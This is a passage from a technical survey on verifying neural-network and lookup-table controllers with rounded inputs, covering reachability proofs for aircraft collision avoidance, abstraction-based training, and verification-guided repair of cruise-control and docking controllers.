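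In a second paper, *Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (2025), Kresse and Lampert built controllers from small lookup tables instead of ordinary neurons. These controllers compare each input with 63 thresholds, roughly a 6-bit resolution, spaced most closely near the input's typical values. The table shows the results of both experiments.

| Robot | Input bits needed by the low-precision network | Median reward, full-precision network | Median reward, lookup-table controller |
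|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3 (8 values) | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Ant | 3 (8 values) | 5,600 | 5,700 |
| Humanoid | 4 (16 values) | 6,200 | 6,100 |
| Hopper | 6 (64 values) | 2,800 | 3,100 |
| HalfCheetah | 8 (256 values) | 11,500 | 7,500 |

The number of values needed per input therefore varies widely between robots. Two of them need only eight, while HalfCheetah needs 256. In a separate test, Kresse and Lampert lowered the precision of the whole network, and HalfCheetah lost reward at 5 bits and below. It also lost reward when they coarsened the inputs and kept everything else at 8 bits. In general, when a low-precision network performed worse than the original, coarse inputs hurt more than coarse weights or outputs. They attribute this to the network being unable to distinguish similar states once their inputs have been rounded to the same value, whereas later layers spread information over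 many neurons.

Similarly, the lookup-table controllers performed worse with only five thresholds per input, but their performance did not collapse, and for most robots 63 thresholds were enough to reach the best reward. HalfCheetah kept improving as the inputs became finer. A controller with 255 thresholds reached a reward of about 10,300, but it also had 16 times as many tables per layer, so the finer inputs account for only part of the gain. At a reward of 7,500, the robot had still learned to run, but it ran more slowly.

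All these controllers learned with the rounding in place, so they could adapt to it. Adding rounding to an already trained network, as Jia and Rinard did, may reduce performance more at the same number of bits. A controller with a high average reward can also still fail in rare cases.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Just Round*, Grossman and Plancher (2022) rounded stored training observations to 12 or 15 bits to save memory, and found no significant loss on four of the same robots. The controllers still received exact inputs when they ran, so the result shows that a network can learn from rounded data, but not that it can act on rounded measurements.

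The robots in these experiments tolerate rounding well but have too many inputs for every combination to be checked. Hopper has 11 inputs, which at 6 bits each gives 2⁶⁶ combinations, or about 7 × 10¹⁹. At a microsecond per run, checking them all would take more than two million years.

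## Safety proofs for a rounded controller and its plant together

Rounding makes the controller constant on each cell, but the plant stays continuous. If a car rounds a gap of 60.2 metres to 60.0, the network returns the command for 60.0 metres, while the real gap is still 60.2 metres and changes from there. With the notation from the first section and the rounding function q, the closed loop is

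xₖ = P(xₖ₋₁, N(q(xₖ₋₁))).

Jia and Rinard verify open-loop properties by running the network on every representative. This gives the command for each cell but does not determine where the plant goes next, because two states in the same cell receive the same command but can move to different cells.

### The error of rounding the plant too

One way to get a finite system is to round the plant as well. The model starts at a representative, computes the next state, rounds it to the nearest representative, and repeats. A computer could follow every run of this model, but the runs can differ greatly from those of the original system.

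Suppose x grows by 0.1 at every step, and the cells have width 1 with the whole numbers as representatives. From 0 the plant moves to 0.1, which rounds back to 0, so the model stays at 0 forever. If every state from 4 upwards is dangerous, a check of the model finds no danger, but the real system reaches 4 in 40 steps.

Each rounding discards a movement of 0.1. This plant never shrinks the difference between two states, so the errors add up to 50 × 0.1 = 5 after 50 steps. The symbolic models of Girard and colleagues also move between grid points, but their guarantee requires an incrementally stable plant, in which earlier errors shrink over time.

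### Linking each cell to every cell it can reach

A sound model, like those that Reissig and colleagues build, links each cell to every cell that its *image* touches. The image is the set of all states that the plant can reach in one step from anywhere in the cell under the cell's command. In the example, the cell around 0 runs from −0.5 to 0.5 and its image runs from −0.4 to 0.6, so the model links the cell to itself and to the cell around 1.

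Whenever the real system moves from x to x′, the state x′ lies in the image of x's cell, so the model has a link from x's cell to the cell containing x′. The model therefore simulates the real system in the sense defined earlier, and a safety proof for the model also holds for the real system.

However, the model also has runs that the real system cannot produce. One stays at 0 forever. Another reaches the cell around 5 in five steps, while the real system needs at least 41. A verifier therefore can't use this model to prove that x eventually reaches 5, or that it takes more than ten steps to do so, although both are true. With cells 0.03 wide, no cell links to itself, and after 50 steps from 0, x lies between 4.5 and about 6 in the model. But this takes 33 times as many cells for a single variable.

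*A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) applies this construction to a network that drives a car out of a valley. The engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so the car has to rock back and forth to build up speed. Cells where the car moves slowly tend to link to themselves, and in the model the car can then stay in such a cell forever. Julian and Kochenderfer split these cells until none linked to itself. With the resulting 341,523 cells, they proved that the car reaches the top from every starting state.

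They also added disturbances to the engine's command. The proof succeeded for disturbances of up to a quarter of full throttle. In simulations, the car still reached the top under worst-case disturbances of half of full throttle. Over-approximation accounts for part of that gap.

Their network reads the exact state, so it may take different actions within one cell, and all of them had to be found. The network verifier ReluVal did this in 73 seconds. Testing 100 random points in each cell took more than twice as long and missed an action in one cell. For a rounded controller, running the network once per cell replaces this step.

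### A forward proof for collision avoidance

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, applied the method to HorizontalCAS, a public system that they modelled on early versions of ACAS Xu. A near collision here means that the aircraft have lost vertical separation and are less than 500 feet apart horizontally. The method has five steps:

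1. Divide the intruder's relative position and heading into 74.1 million cells, with the smallest ones near the own aircraft.
2. For each cell and each of the 40 networks, ask the verifier which of the five advisories can occur there.
3. Mark every cell as reachable at 80 seconds before the loss of vertical separation.
4. For each second, replace the reachable cells with all the cells that they link to. Add the cells at the edge of the sensor range, where a new intruder may appear.
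5. Stop when the set contains a near collision or no longer changes.

The set stopped changing 115 seconds after the loss of vertical separation, and the aircraft always stayed at least 1,046 feet apart. Since further steps would repeat the same set, the proof holds for unlimited time. It covers the unrounded networks, but only when the controlled aircraft flies at 200 feet per second and the intruder flies straight at 185 feet per second.

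The proof failed when both aircraft had the same speed, because over-approximation let the intruder in the model move closer than a real one could, much like the run that crosses five cells in five steps. It also failed when Julian and Kochenderfer let the turn rates vary slightly. They then retrained the networks to give advisories earlier and proved the new networks safe for turn rates within 0.2 degrees per second of the nominal values.

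The forward method can include uncertain behaviour by adding links. For VerticalCAS, a similar system that advises climbs and descents, Julian and Kochenderfer modelled pilots who react up to three seconds late. The model then contained near collisions, because the networks kept reversing their advice while the pilot was still following the previous advice. A rule against a second reversal removed the near collisions.

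### Searching backward from a collision

Bak and Tran analysed the larger ACAS Xu networks over the full range of speeds by rounding the state and searching backward from the collisions. The unsafe circle has a radius of 500 feet and the operating range has a radius of 60,760 feet, so the circle covers only about 1/15,000 of the operating range's area.

The safety analysis assumes favourable conditions: the intruder flies straight, both aircraft keep a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the own aircraft follows every advisory immediately and exactly. When the advisory is "clear of conflict", the own aircraft flies straight. A system that fails under these conditions can't be safe under a harder set of conditions that includes them.

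With a constant turn rate, the equations for the positions and velocities are linear, so multiplying the current state by a fixed matrix gives the state one second later, and multiplying by the inverse matrix gives the state one second earlier. A set with flat sides keeps flat sides under either map, so a program can compute its predecessors exactly. It therefore helps to round positions on a rectangular grid instead of rounding the network's own inputs, distance and angle, which would produce cells with curved sides.

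The search works as follows:

1. Split the unsafe states into cells by relative position, heading and the two speeds. Make a copy of each cell for every possible last advisory, and for aircraft at the same altitude or converging vertically.
2. Take one cell with its last advisory a, and compute all the states from which a leads into the cell within one second.
3. Find the rounding cells that this set of predecessors touches. Run the network on each representative, once for each of the five advisories that could have come before a.
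4. Keep the cells where the network returns a. In the others, the rounded controller would have chosen a different advisory.
5. If a kept cell lies entirely beyond 60,760 feet, report a path from a starting state to a collision.
6. Otherwise, cut the set of predecessors down to the kept cells and repeat from step 2 with each piece.

When no pieces are left, no run can reach that unsafe cell.

The program uses the cells only to determine the command. It moves the set itself and never enlarges it to whole cells, so it avoids the false runs of the linked model. In the drift example, going back 50 steps from the cell around 5 gives exactly the cell around 0.

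The drawback is that the number of pieces grows. If one of nine cells has the wrong advisory, the remaining set may no longer be convex, and the program continues with eight separate pieces even where three would be enough. The input quantization project that Bak leads at Stony Brook University includes a plan to store such irregular sets as decision diagrams.

The proof that the search is sound works backward from a collision. Suppose the rounded system has a run s₁, s₂, …, sₙ from a starting state to a collision.

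- The cells cover all unsafe states, so sₙ lies in one of them.
- The state sₙ₋₁ moves to sₙ under some advisory a, so it belongs to the predecessors that the program computes for a.
- The rounded controller gave a in sₙ₋₁, which means that the network returns a on the representative of that cell. The program therefore keeps the cell, and sₙ₋₁ lies in a piece that it examines next.

The same argument applies to sₙ₋₂ and so on back to s₁, where the search reports the path. If the search ends without reporting a path, no such run exists.

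### Refining the cells

A path in the rounded system may not exist in the original one. Bak and Tran therefore take a point from the middle of the reported starting set and replay the encounter with the unrounded network. If the replay ends in a collision, the original system is unsafe. If it doesn't, they halve the cell width for position, speed or heading, alternating among the three, and search again. According to their second theorem, this process always ends, either with a proof that the rounded system is safe or with a collision in the original system.

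The main part of the proof assumes that the original system is *robustly unsafe*. This means that there is a small ball of starting states that all receive the same sequence of advisories and all end in a collision. The argument has three steps:

1. Each advisory multiplies the state by an invertible matrix, so the whole sequence does too. It turns the ball into an ellipsoid with positive volume inside the unsafe set.
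2. Once the cells are small enough, one unsafe cell lies entirely inside the ellipsoid.
3. Every starting point that the search finds for this cell lies in the ball, so its replay ends in a real collision.

Step 3 doesn't follow from the other two. It requires the search to go back through the original sequence of advisories, but the search uses the advisories at the representatives, and the proof never shows that these match. A state near the boundary between two advisories can lie on the opposite side from its representative. The search may then miss the real path, or reach the same cell by a path that exists only in the rounded system.

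The gap looks repairable if the winning advisory has a clear lead at every step of the runs from the ball and the network's inputs don't jump near those runs. The scores then change continuously, so with small enough cells the network gives the same advisory at each representative as at the states around it, and the search can find the real path. If the first replay ends safely, the program must also try other paths and cells.

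For systems that are unsafe but not robustly so, the proof relies on the finite precision of computer numbers. Repeatedly halving the cells must eventually reach the spacing between neighbouring 32-bit numbers, which is about 0.004 feet for positions near 60,000 feet. Starting from 500-foot cells, this takes 17 halvings and about 17 billion times as many position cells. Bak and Tran acknowledge that this is less practical and suggest refining only the regions where the search has found a path.

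Other results on continuous systems also assume some form of robustness. *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009) describes Fränzle's proof that safety is decidable on a bounded, closed domain if every system either is unsafe or remains safe under some small perturbation. It also describes Henzinger and Raskin's definition of robustness, which is different and leaves the main questions undecidable.

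### Collisions and proofs for ACAS Xu

Bak and Tran first tried to prove safety for all speeds, with cells 500 feet wide in position, 100 feet per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading. This gave 1,267,200 unsafe cells. The search usually found a path to a collision in less than a minute, and the replays showed real collisions in the original system. The table lists four collisions from this and later searches. The last column, calculated from the starting values that Bak and Tran report, gives what the separation would have been if the own aircraft had ignored the system and flown straight.

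| Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | What the system did | Final separation (ft) | Separation in straight flight (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | Advised a turn as soon as the intruder was in range | 309 | 493 |
| 114 | 1,100 | Turned the aircraft back into the intruder's path | 254 | about 4,300 |
| 964 | 1,198 | Advised right turns for 70 seconds | 498.5 | about 56,000 |
| 111 | 390 | Switched from weak left to strong right | under 500 | under 500 |

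The collisions in the second and third encounters would not have happened without the system. In the third, the aircraft start at different altitudes and lose vertical separation after 75 seconds. If they had flown straight, they would have passed each other long before that.

In the fourth encounter, the intruder is almost directly behind the own aircraft when the advisory changes. The network receives the intruder's direction as an angle between −π and π, which jumps from one end of the range to the other directly behind the aircraft. Two nearly identical states can therefore give the network very different inputs. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause of the collision. The HorizontalCAS networks in the forward proof avoid it for the intruder's position because they take two rectangular coordinates instead of a distance and an angle.

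Many of the collisions involve a slow own aircraft and a fast intruder. Bak and Tran therefore restricted the own aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and halved the cell widths for position and speed. The search then proved the rounded system safe, checking 3.7 million unsafe cells in 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the rounded system was unsafe, and refining the cells led to the real collision at 964.1 feet per second.

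The proof therefore covers only speeds of the controlled aircraft above about 680 miles per hour, faster than airliners normally cruise. It also checks for collisions only once a second. At these speeds, an aircraft that meets an oncoming intruder can cross the 1,000-foot circle between two checks. The search covers every starting position, so it would usually find a similar encounter in which the aircraft is inside the circle at the moment of a check. But the advisories in that encounter come at slightly different points, so the proof doesn't strictly rule out a collision between checks. Bak and Tran point to existing methods that close this gap by enlarging the sets to cover the motion within each second.

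They also compared the search with random simulation. Under the same assumptions as the proof, they ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters for aircraft at the same altitude and another 100 for aircraft converging vertically.

| | Same altitude | Converging vertically |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions per 1.5 million simulations | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest own aircraft in a simulated collision (ft/s) | 452.3 | 343.0 |
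| Fastest own aircraft in a collision from the search (ft/s) | 881.6 | 964.1 |

Simulation therefore finds collisions, in about one in 88,000 encounters at the same altitude and one in 21 million with vertical convergence. But it missed the more extreme cases. At the same altitude, the slowest intruder in any simulated collision flew at 927.6 feet per second, while the search found a collision with an intruder flying at 390.1. The 1.5 million encounters in the earlier certification work included sensor noise and uncertain manoeuvres, so a collision there could have come from the noise. The new collisions occur with perfect sensors and perfect obedience, so the system itself is the cause.

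### Comparing the forward and backward methods

Bak and Tran also ran their search with the two speeds from the HorizontalCAS proof. The search took 60.6 seconds, compared with 227 CPU-hours for the forward method, but the two calculations solved different problems.

| | Forward method | Backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Original network | Rounded network |
| Size of each network | 5 layers of 25 neurons | 6 layers of 50 neurons |
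| Operating range | 50,000 ft | 60,760 ft |
| Cells | 74.1 million, over the whole range | 38,400, over the unsafe states |
| Time | 227 CPU-hours | 60.6 seconds on 128 virtual processors |
| Result | Safe | Safe |

If all 128 processors were busy throughout, the backward search used about 2.2 CPU-hours, roughly a hundredth of the forward method's 227. Much of the difference comes from rounding, which let the backward search run the network only on representatives. The forward method spent its time on 14.8 billion verifier queries about what the network can do in each cell.

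Those queries produced a stronger result, since the forward proof applies to the network at every input. The forward method can also allow for varying turn rates and pilots who respond late, while the backward search in this form requires one exact motion for each advisory. The backward search is more useful when a system is unsafe, because a path it finds exists in the rounded system and is easy to replay in the original, while a path in the linked model may be a false alarm.

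### Controllers that are constant on boxes by design

A decision tree that compares one variable at a time with a threshold gives a single command throughout each box of states, so it needs no rounding. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) studies such trees with a continuous plant and proves that safety over unlimited time is undecidable, even if the command alone determines how the state changes. For a fixed number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete. An engineer can turn any such tree into a rounded network with uneven cells, so rounding doesn't make closed-loop safety over unlimited time decidable.

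Their program follows sets of states through the plant and splits them at the thresholds. It also covers the time between control steps, because a system can be safe at every check and still be unsafe in between, like the quadrotor in their example that briefly leaves its safety corridor. For a pole on a cart, the program eventually found no new states, which proved that the tree keeps the pole balanced forever.

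*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar forward method in discrete time. It cuts each reachable box along the tree's thresholds, moves each piece under its own command, and drops any piece that lies inside another with the same command. The cuts are exact, but moving the pieces over-approximates the plant, so an "unsafe" result may be a false alarm. On a pole-balancing task with a 200-step limit, the program verified the original trees for 63.8 steps on average. Of the trees with a nearly perfect average reward, it verified none for the full 200 steps and one for only 27.

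### From the rounded controller to the original

A proof that the rounded system is safe doesn't prove that the original system is safe. Suppose a plant moves by x′ = x + u, and a network returns 0 at every representative but has a narrow spike of height 100 at x = 0.2. The rounded system never moves, so it is safe from any start outside the danger zone, but an unrounded run that starts at 0.2 jumps to 100.2, which could be in the danger zone. The refinement process wouldn't discover this, because it stops once it proves the rounded system safe. For the same reason, Bak and Tran's proof for own speeds above 1,000 feet per second holds only if the aircraft rounds its state before running the networks.

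A proof about the original network has to account for every action the network can take within a cell. Much like the forward method, *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) does this by dividing the state space into boxes and using a network verifier to find the possible actions in each.

Backward analysis is also possible without rounding. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* computes exact predecessor sets for ReLU networks with linear plants. It describes these sets with continuous and binary variables, and checking whether such a set is empty requires solving a mixed-integer program.

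In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) extend backward analysis to nonlinear plants, for which exact sets usually can't be computed. They compute one set that contains all the states that can lead to a given target and another that contains only such states. If the target is the danger zone, the system is safe when the larger set contains no starting state, and has a real violation when the smaller set contains one. Akinwande and colleagues combine both sets with forward analysis and report that their algorithms significantly outperform earlier ones on benchmarks.

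*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) proves safety in two steps, without computing reachable sets. An engineer first proves that a rule for choosing actions keeps the plant safe forever. For example, a robot at distance p from a wall never hits it if the speed v it chooses for the next T seconds always keeps p − Tv from being negative. A verifier then checks that the network always obeys the rule, which is an open-loop property. For adaptive cruise control, where a network keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead, the check took 47 to 300 seconds and gave either a proof for unlimited time or a complete list of violations. The method depends on someone finding a suitable rule and proving it safe.

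*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* extends this approach to bounded errors in measurements, calculations and commands. Rounding is a measurement error no larger than the cell radius, so a proof that holds for every error of that size covers both the rounded and the original controller. Some rules tolerate no error. If the robot can only stand still or move forward, even the slightest unintended forward speed right next to the wall causes a collision. If the robot can also reverse, a rule can include a margin for error.

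## Training controllers on groups of states

Jia and Rinard, like Bak and Tran, added rounding to networks that had been trained on exact inputs. An engineer can instead choose the cells first and then train a network that receives only the cell. This avoids having to search a trained network for groups of states with the same action. That search would often fail, because a network that outputs an acceleration can return a slightly different number for every state. A network that receives only the cell outputs the same action throughout it, and training can adapt the network to the cells.

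### The abstraction layer

Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022), in *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, build the cells into the network with an *abstraction layer* between the inputs and the first hidden layer. The layer has two neurons for each state variable x, which output the lower and upper ends of the interval that contains x. If the variable's range starts at L and every interval has width d, the two outputs are

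l = L + d · ⌊(x − L)/d⌋ and u = l + d,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. With L = 0 and d = 0.1, the state (0.35, 0.25) becomes the four numbers 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3. Every other state in that cell produces the same four numbers, so the later layers return the same action whatever their weights are.

Training keeps the abstraction layer fixed and adjusts the other layers with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. On seven tasks, the abstraction layer added 1 to 8 seconds to training runs that otherwise took 3 to 50 seconds. Tian and colleagues trained each controller five times, and the rewards rose in much the same way with and without the layer.

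### Reachable sets without analysing the network

Their verification program, BBReach, uses the network only to look up actions. At each control step it does the following:

1. Cut every box of reachable states along the cell boundaries.
2. Pick any state in each piece and run the network on it. The result is the action for the whole piece.
3. Compute a box that contains every state the plant can reach from the piece under that action.
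4. Merge boxes that nearly line up, and continue with the next control step.

Suppose a plant has two state variables, where x₁ changes at the rate x₂ − x₁³ and x₂ changes at the rate a, the controller's action. A box with x₁ from 0.15 to 0.25 and x₂ from 0.15 to 0.3 overlaps four cells of width 0.1, so the program cuts it into four pieces. One piece has x₁ from 0.15 to 0.2 and x₂ from 0.2 to 0.3. If the network returns a = 0.5 for that piece, then 0.1 seconds later x₁ lies between 0.172 and 0.232 and x₂ between 0.25 and 0.35.

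Like Bak and Tran's backward search, BBReach uses the cells only to determine the action and never enlarges a set to whole cells, so all its over-approximation comes from the plant and from merging. Polar, a 2022 tool for ordinary networks, must also replace the network with a polynomial and an error interval. On the same plant, with an ordinary network, that interval grew from ±0.98 in the third step to ±4.47 in the fourth.

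Merging is necessary because each new box can straddle several cells, so the number of boxes would otherwise multiply at every step. Merging also adds some states that the system can't reach. In one of the paper's examples, two neighbouring boxes merge into a rectangle with 28 per cent more area than the two combined. In the experiments, merging kept the number of boxes small and stable.

Tian and colleagues compared BBReach with Polar and Verisig 2.0, a 2021 tool, on 28 controllers for the seven tasks. Each controller had to reach a goal region without entering an unsafe one. BBReach verified all 28, Polar verified 24, and Verisig 2.0 verified 11. Verisig 2.0 doesn't support ReLUs, which rules out half of the networks. The table gives times on one processor core for the larger networks with smooth neurons, which had three or four layers of 100 or 200 neurons each.

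| Task | State variables | Cell width | BBReach | Polar | Verisig 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 2 | 0.02 | 43 s | 125 s | 413 s |
| B2 | 2 | 0.1 | 11 s | not finished | not finished |
| B3 | 2 | 0.2 | 4 s | 91 s | 357 s |
| B4 | 3 | 0.2 | 1 s | 27 s | 114 s |
| B5 | 3 | 0.1 | 8 s | 157 s | 1,443 s |
| Tora (a cart on a spring) | 4 | 0.2 | 112 s | not finished | not finished |
| Car following | 6 | 0.1 to 1 | 15 s | 677 s | 2,617 s |

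BBReach takes about as long for a large network as for a small one, because a larger network makes each lookup only slightly slower. Its speed depends on the cells, and finer ones take longer. Polar was faster on small ReLU networks when the cells were fine, taking 3 seconds for one B1 controller while BBReach took 43. The largest speed-up over Polar that the paper reports is a factor of 182, but this compares BBReach on 20 cores with Polar on one. When both use one core, the largest is about 45.

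These comparisons involve different controllers, since BBReach can't verify an ordinary network and the other tools ran on networks without the extra layer. The starting regions are also small. Tora's is only about a tenth of a cell wide in each direction. Tools for ordinary networks have also improved. All four in the 2026 competition proved a car-following benchmark within seconds, although with a smaller network.

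### Splitting cells during training

Tian and colleagues chose the cell widths by hand. Jin, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Trainify*, let verification determine where the cells need to be smaller:

1. Start with a few large cells and train a network on them.
2. Build a finite model that links each cell to the cells the plant can reach from it under the network's action.
3. Run a model checker on the required properties. If they all hold, stop.
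4. Otherwise, split the cells where the checker found a violation, and resume training with the smaller cells.

Because the model over-approximates the plant, the loop can only prove properties of all possible runs, such as "the car never leaves the road" or "the car always reaches the hilltop eventually". A proof of the second kind can fail because the model contains false runs that stay in one cell forever. Splitting the cell can remove these runs, as in Julian and Kochenderfer's valley task.

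Splitting produces cells of many different sizes, so the program stores them in a search tree that quickly finds the cell containing a given state. Jin and colleagues report that, on six standard control tasks, the resulting controllers satisfied the required properties more reliably than conventionally trained ones and earned competitive rewards.

The loop is not guaranteed to end, though. All cells share one network, so training that fixes the action in one cell can change it in a cell that had already passed. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) describes another method that uses verification results to guide training. This method needed fewer training steps than Trainify on most tasks, but the paper predicts that Trainify's verification would be faster because Trainify treats the network as a black box.

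### A linear rule in each cell

A controller that applies one constant action per cell needs small cells to steer precisely. For example, with the plant x′ = x + u, the feedback u = −x/2 halves the width of every interval of states at each step. A constant action moves all states in a cell by the same amount, so an interval inside the cell keeps its width.

Tian, Zhi and colleagues, in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks* (2023), therefore give each cell a linear rule,

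a = b + c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ.

The network receives the cell and returns the coefficients b, c₁, …, cₙ, which the controller applies to the exact state. After training, a program runs the network once per cell and records the resulting linear rule. Flow*, an existing tool for hybrid systems, can then verify the closed loop with these rules in place of the network. The rules are exactly equivalent to the network, so replacing it introduces no error.

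The table shows how many cells each kind of controller needed to reach a set reward, and how long verification took with linear rules.

| Task | State variables | Cells, linear rules | Cells, constant actions | Verification time, linear rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 s |
| B2 | 2 | 4 | 100 | 0.6 s |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 16 | 254 | 151 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 1 | 412 | 1,054 s |

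All 26 controllers passed verification, which was up to 438 times as fast as Verisig 2.0 and up to 55 times as fast as Polar. For tasks B1 to B5, however, the property only required reaching the goal, with no unsafe region to avoid.

For the quadrotor, the computation covered 15 control steps, while Polar and Verisig 2.0 reached their two-hour limit after two steps. But the experiment used a single cell, so the abstraction layer always outputs the same numbers and the trained network is just a linear controller with 39 constants (13 coefficients for each of three commands). A linear controller can therefore do this task and is easy to verify, but the experiment doesn't show that dividing a 12-dimensional space into cells is practical. CORA has since verified an ordinary network on a 12-variable quadrotor benchmark in under a minute.

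Rules in neighbouring cells also give slightly different actions at their shared boundary. In the paper's example for B2, the action at x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 jumps from −2.07 to −2.24 as the state crosses the boundary. To test whether such jumps make the controller fragile, Tian and colleagues added noise to the measured state, and the rewards fell about as much as with ordinary networks.

### Controllers made of lookup tables

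The lookup-table controllers that Kresse and Lampert tested on walking robots also group their inputs before training. Kresse and Lampert call them *Differentiable Weightless Controllers* because the tables replace the weights of an ordinary network.

The controller first turns each measurement into a row of bits, one for each threshold. A bit is 1 if the measurement is at or above its threshold. With thresholds at 10, 20, 30 and 40 metres, a gap of 25 metres becomes 1, 1, 0, 0. All gaps of at least 20 but less than 30 metres give the same bits, so the thresholds define the cells.

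Two layers of 1,024 tables process the bits. Each table takes six bits from the previous layer and stores one output bit for each of their 64 combinations. For each motor, the controller counts the ones output by a group of tables in the last layer and converts the count to a command.

Ordinary training needs a gradient, which a table of zeros and ones doesn't have. Kresse and Lampert instead use an estimate of how the output would change for other combinations of the input bits. Training determines both the contents of each table and which bits it takes as input.

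On the four robots where these controllers roughly matched ordinary networks, the middle halves of the results from ten training runs overlapped. On HalfCheetah, the middle half ranged from 7,100 to 7,900 for the tables and from 10,100 to 11,900 for the ordinary networks. With noise added to the measurements, the standard-sized controllers did about as well as ordinary networks or better.

Training takes much more computation than running the finished controller. On a small programmable chip, computing one action takes two or three clock cycles and about 2 nanojoules. Training also groups some states that the thresholds alone would keep separate. On average, the humanoid robot's controller connects only 275 of its 376 inputs to its tables, so states that differ only in the other inputs always get the same action.

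The main advantage for verification is that an engineer can change the action in one cell without changing it in any other. An engineer who retrains an ordinary network cannot confine the change in this way.

### Repairing a controller that fails verification

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, use this advantage in a program called ReachECO. (An ECO, or engineering change order, is a small patch to an existing circuit.) The program works on any controller that takes a constant action in each of finitely many box-shaped cells.

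Removing the last action before a collision is usually not enough. In the cruise control benchmark, the controller chooses a relative acceleration every 0.1 seconds and can brake at up to 100 metres per second squared, over ten times what a road car can manage. A car closing on the one ahead at 80 metres per second needs 80²/200 = 32 metres to avoid a collision. If the controller never brakes, the gap shrinks from 37 metres to 29, 21, 13 and 5 before the cars collide. At 5 metres, every available action leads to a collision.

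ReachECO alternates between looking forward and looking back:

1. Compute the reachable boxes step by step, as BBReach does, until some box can enter the unsafe set.
2. Search for other actions that keep this box safe for one step. If none exist, go back to the box it came from and search for two safe steps, then three, and so on.
3. Choose one action for every cell so that all the repairs found so far work together.
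4. Resume the forward computation from the earliest step that the changes affect.

In the example, the search fails at 5 metres and at 13 metres. At 21 metres, full braking gives the three safe steps the search requires and leaves a gap of 1.5 metres, so the first repair is to brake there. But the cars are still closing at 50 metres per second, and the forward computation finds a collision one step later. The second repair is to brake at 29 metres, which again only delays the collision. The third is to brake at 37 metres, and the gap then never falls below 5 metres.

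To shorten these searches, the program keeps a *losing set* of states from which no available action can prevent an eventual failure. The set starts with the unsafe states, and the program adds any box from which every action leads into the set. It then treats a step into the set as a failure, even if the collision is several steps away. For starting gaps up to 30 metres, this reduced the average time for verification and repair from 163 to 29 seconds. When the program had the exact losing set from the start, it needed 3 seconds.

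After the first action, the reachable states may fall into several cells, so the search must find a safe action for each of them and for every cell that follows. ReachECO keeps every safe option it finds because repairs for different failures can conflict, for example by requiring the controller to steer in opposite directions in the same cell. A constraint solver looks for a choice of actions that satisfies all the repairs, preferring actions close to the original ones. If there is none, ReachECO moves some of the conflicting repairs to an earlier step, where a different action may avoid the cell where they conflict.

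### What the three theorems guarantee

Kresse and colleagues prove three theorems about the procedure.

- **Soundness.** If ReachECO returns a controller, no run from the starting region enters the unsafe set within the stated number of steps, or ever, if the reachable set has stopped growing. In tasks with a goal region, the guarantee ends when the system reaches the goal. The theorem assumes that the computed boxes contain every real behaviour, including behaviour between control steps.
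- **Termination.** With finitely many cells, actions and steps, the procedure always stops, provided the constraint solver finds a joint repair whenever one exists. It may stop with the answer "unknown".
- **Completeness.** Suppose some choice of one available action per cell would pass the verifier's own test from the whole starting region. If the search tries every action, ReachECO returns a safe controller.

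The proof of termination works because each new repair rules out the controller that has just failed, and there are only finitely many controllers. In the cruise control task, with 12 possible actions in each of about 6,700 cells, the number of controllers has more than 7,000 digits, so the theorem gives no useful limit on the running time.

Completeness is relative to the cells and the over-approximation. ReachECO can return "unknown" even when a safe controller exists, because that controller may need smaller cells, or the verifier may reject it because the verifier's boxes are too large. The passing controller must also avoid the losing set that the program has built up. Kresse and colleagues call the exhaustive search "largely aspirational", because trying every action takes too long. By a corollary, the search need only include the actions of some controller that would pass, but an engineer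 usually can't know in advance whether it does.

### Repairs on three tasks

Kresse and colleagues trained and then repaired lookup-table controllers for three tasks. The cruise control column gives averages for the version that started with only the unsafe set and tried only full braking as a repair.

| | Cruise control | Spacecraft docking | Car among obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 4 | 4 |
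| Controllers | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Cells | about 6,700 | about 690 million | 40,000 |
| Cells changed | 153 | 0, 5 and 3,309 | 39 |
| Time | 19 s | 15 to 65 minutes | 42 s |
| Proved safe | for all time | until docked | until the goal, within 100 steps |

The five cruise controllers collided in 12 to 33 per cent of simulated runs before the repair and in none afterwards. The proof covers starting gaps up to 100 metres and about 96 per cent of the approaching states from which braking can still prevent a collision. The changes were mostly near the boundary of the losing set, although the program didn't start with that boundary. When it had the exact boundary, the average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, because collisions carry a large penalty.

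Retraining changed far more of the controller's behaviour than ReachECO did. One method verified the same kind of controller with BBReach and retrained it on the failures. It needed the exact losing set and eventually produced safe controllers, but it changed the action in 97 per cent of states. ReachECO, given the same information, changed it in 8 per cent. Another method retrained ordinary networks with a reward for keeping a distance, without using the losing set. All five of its controllers had at least one collision in simulation.

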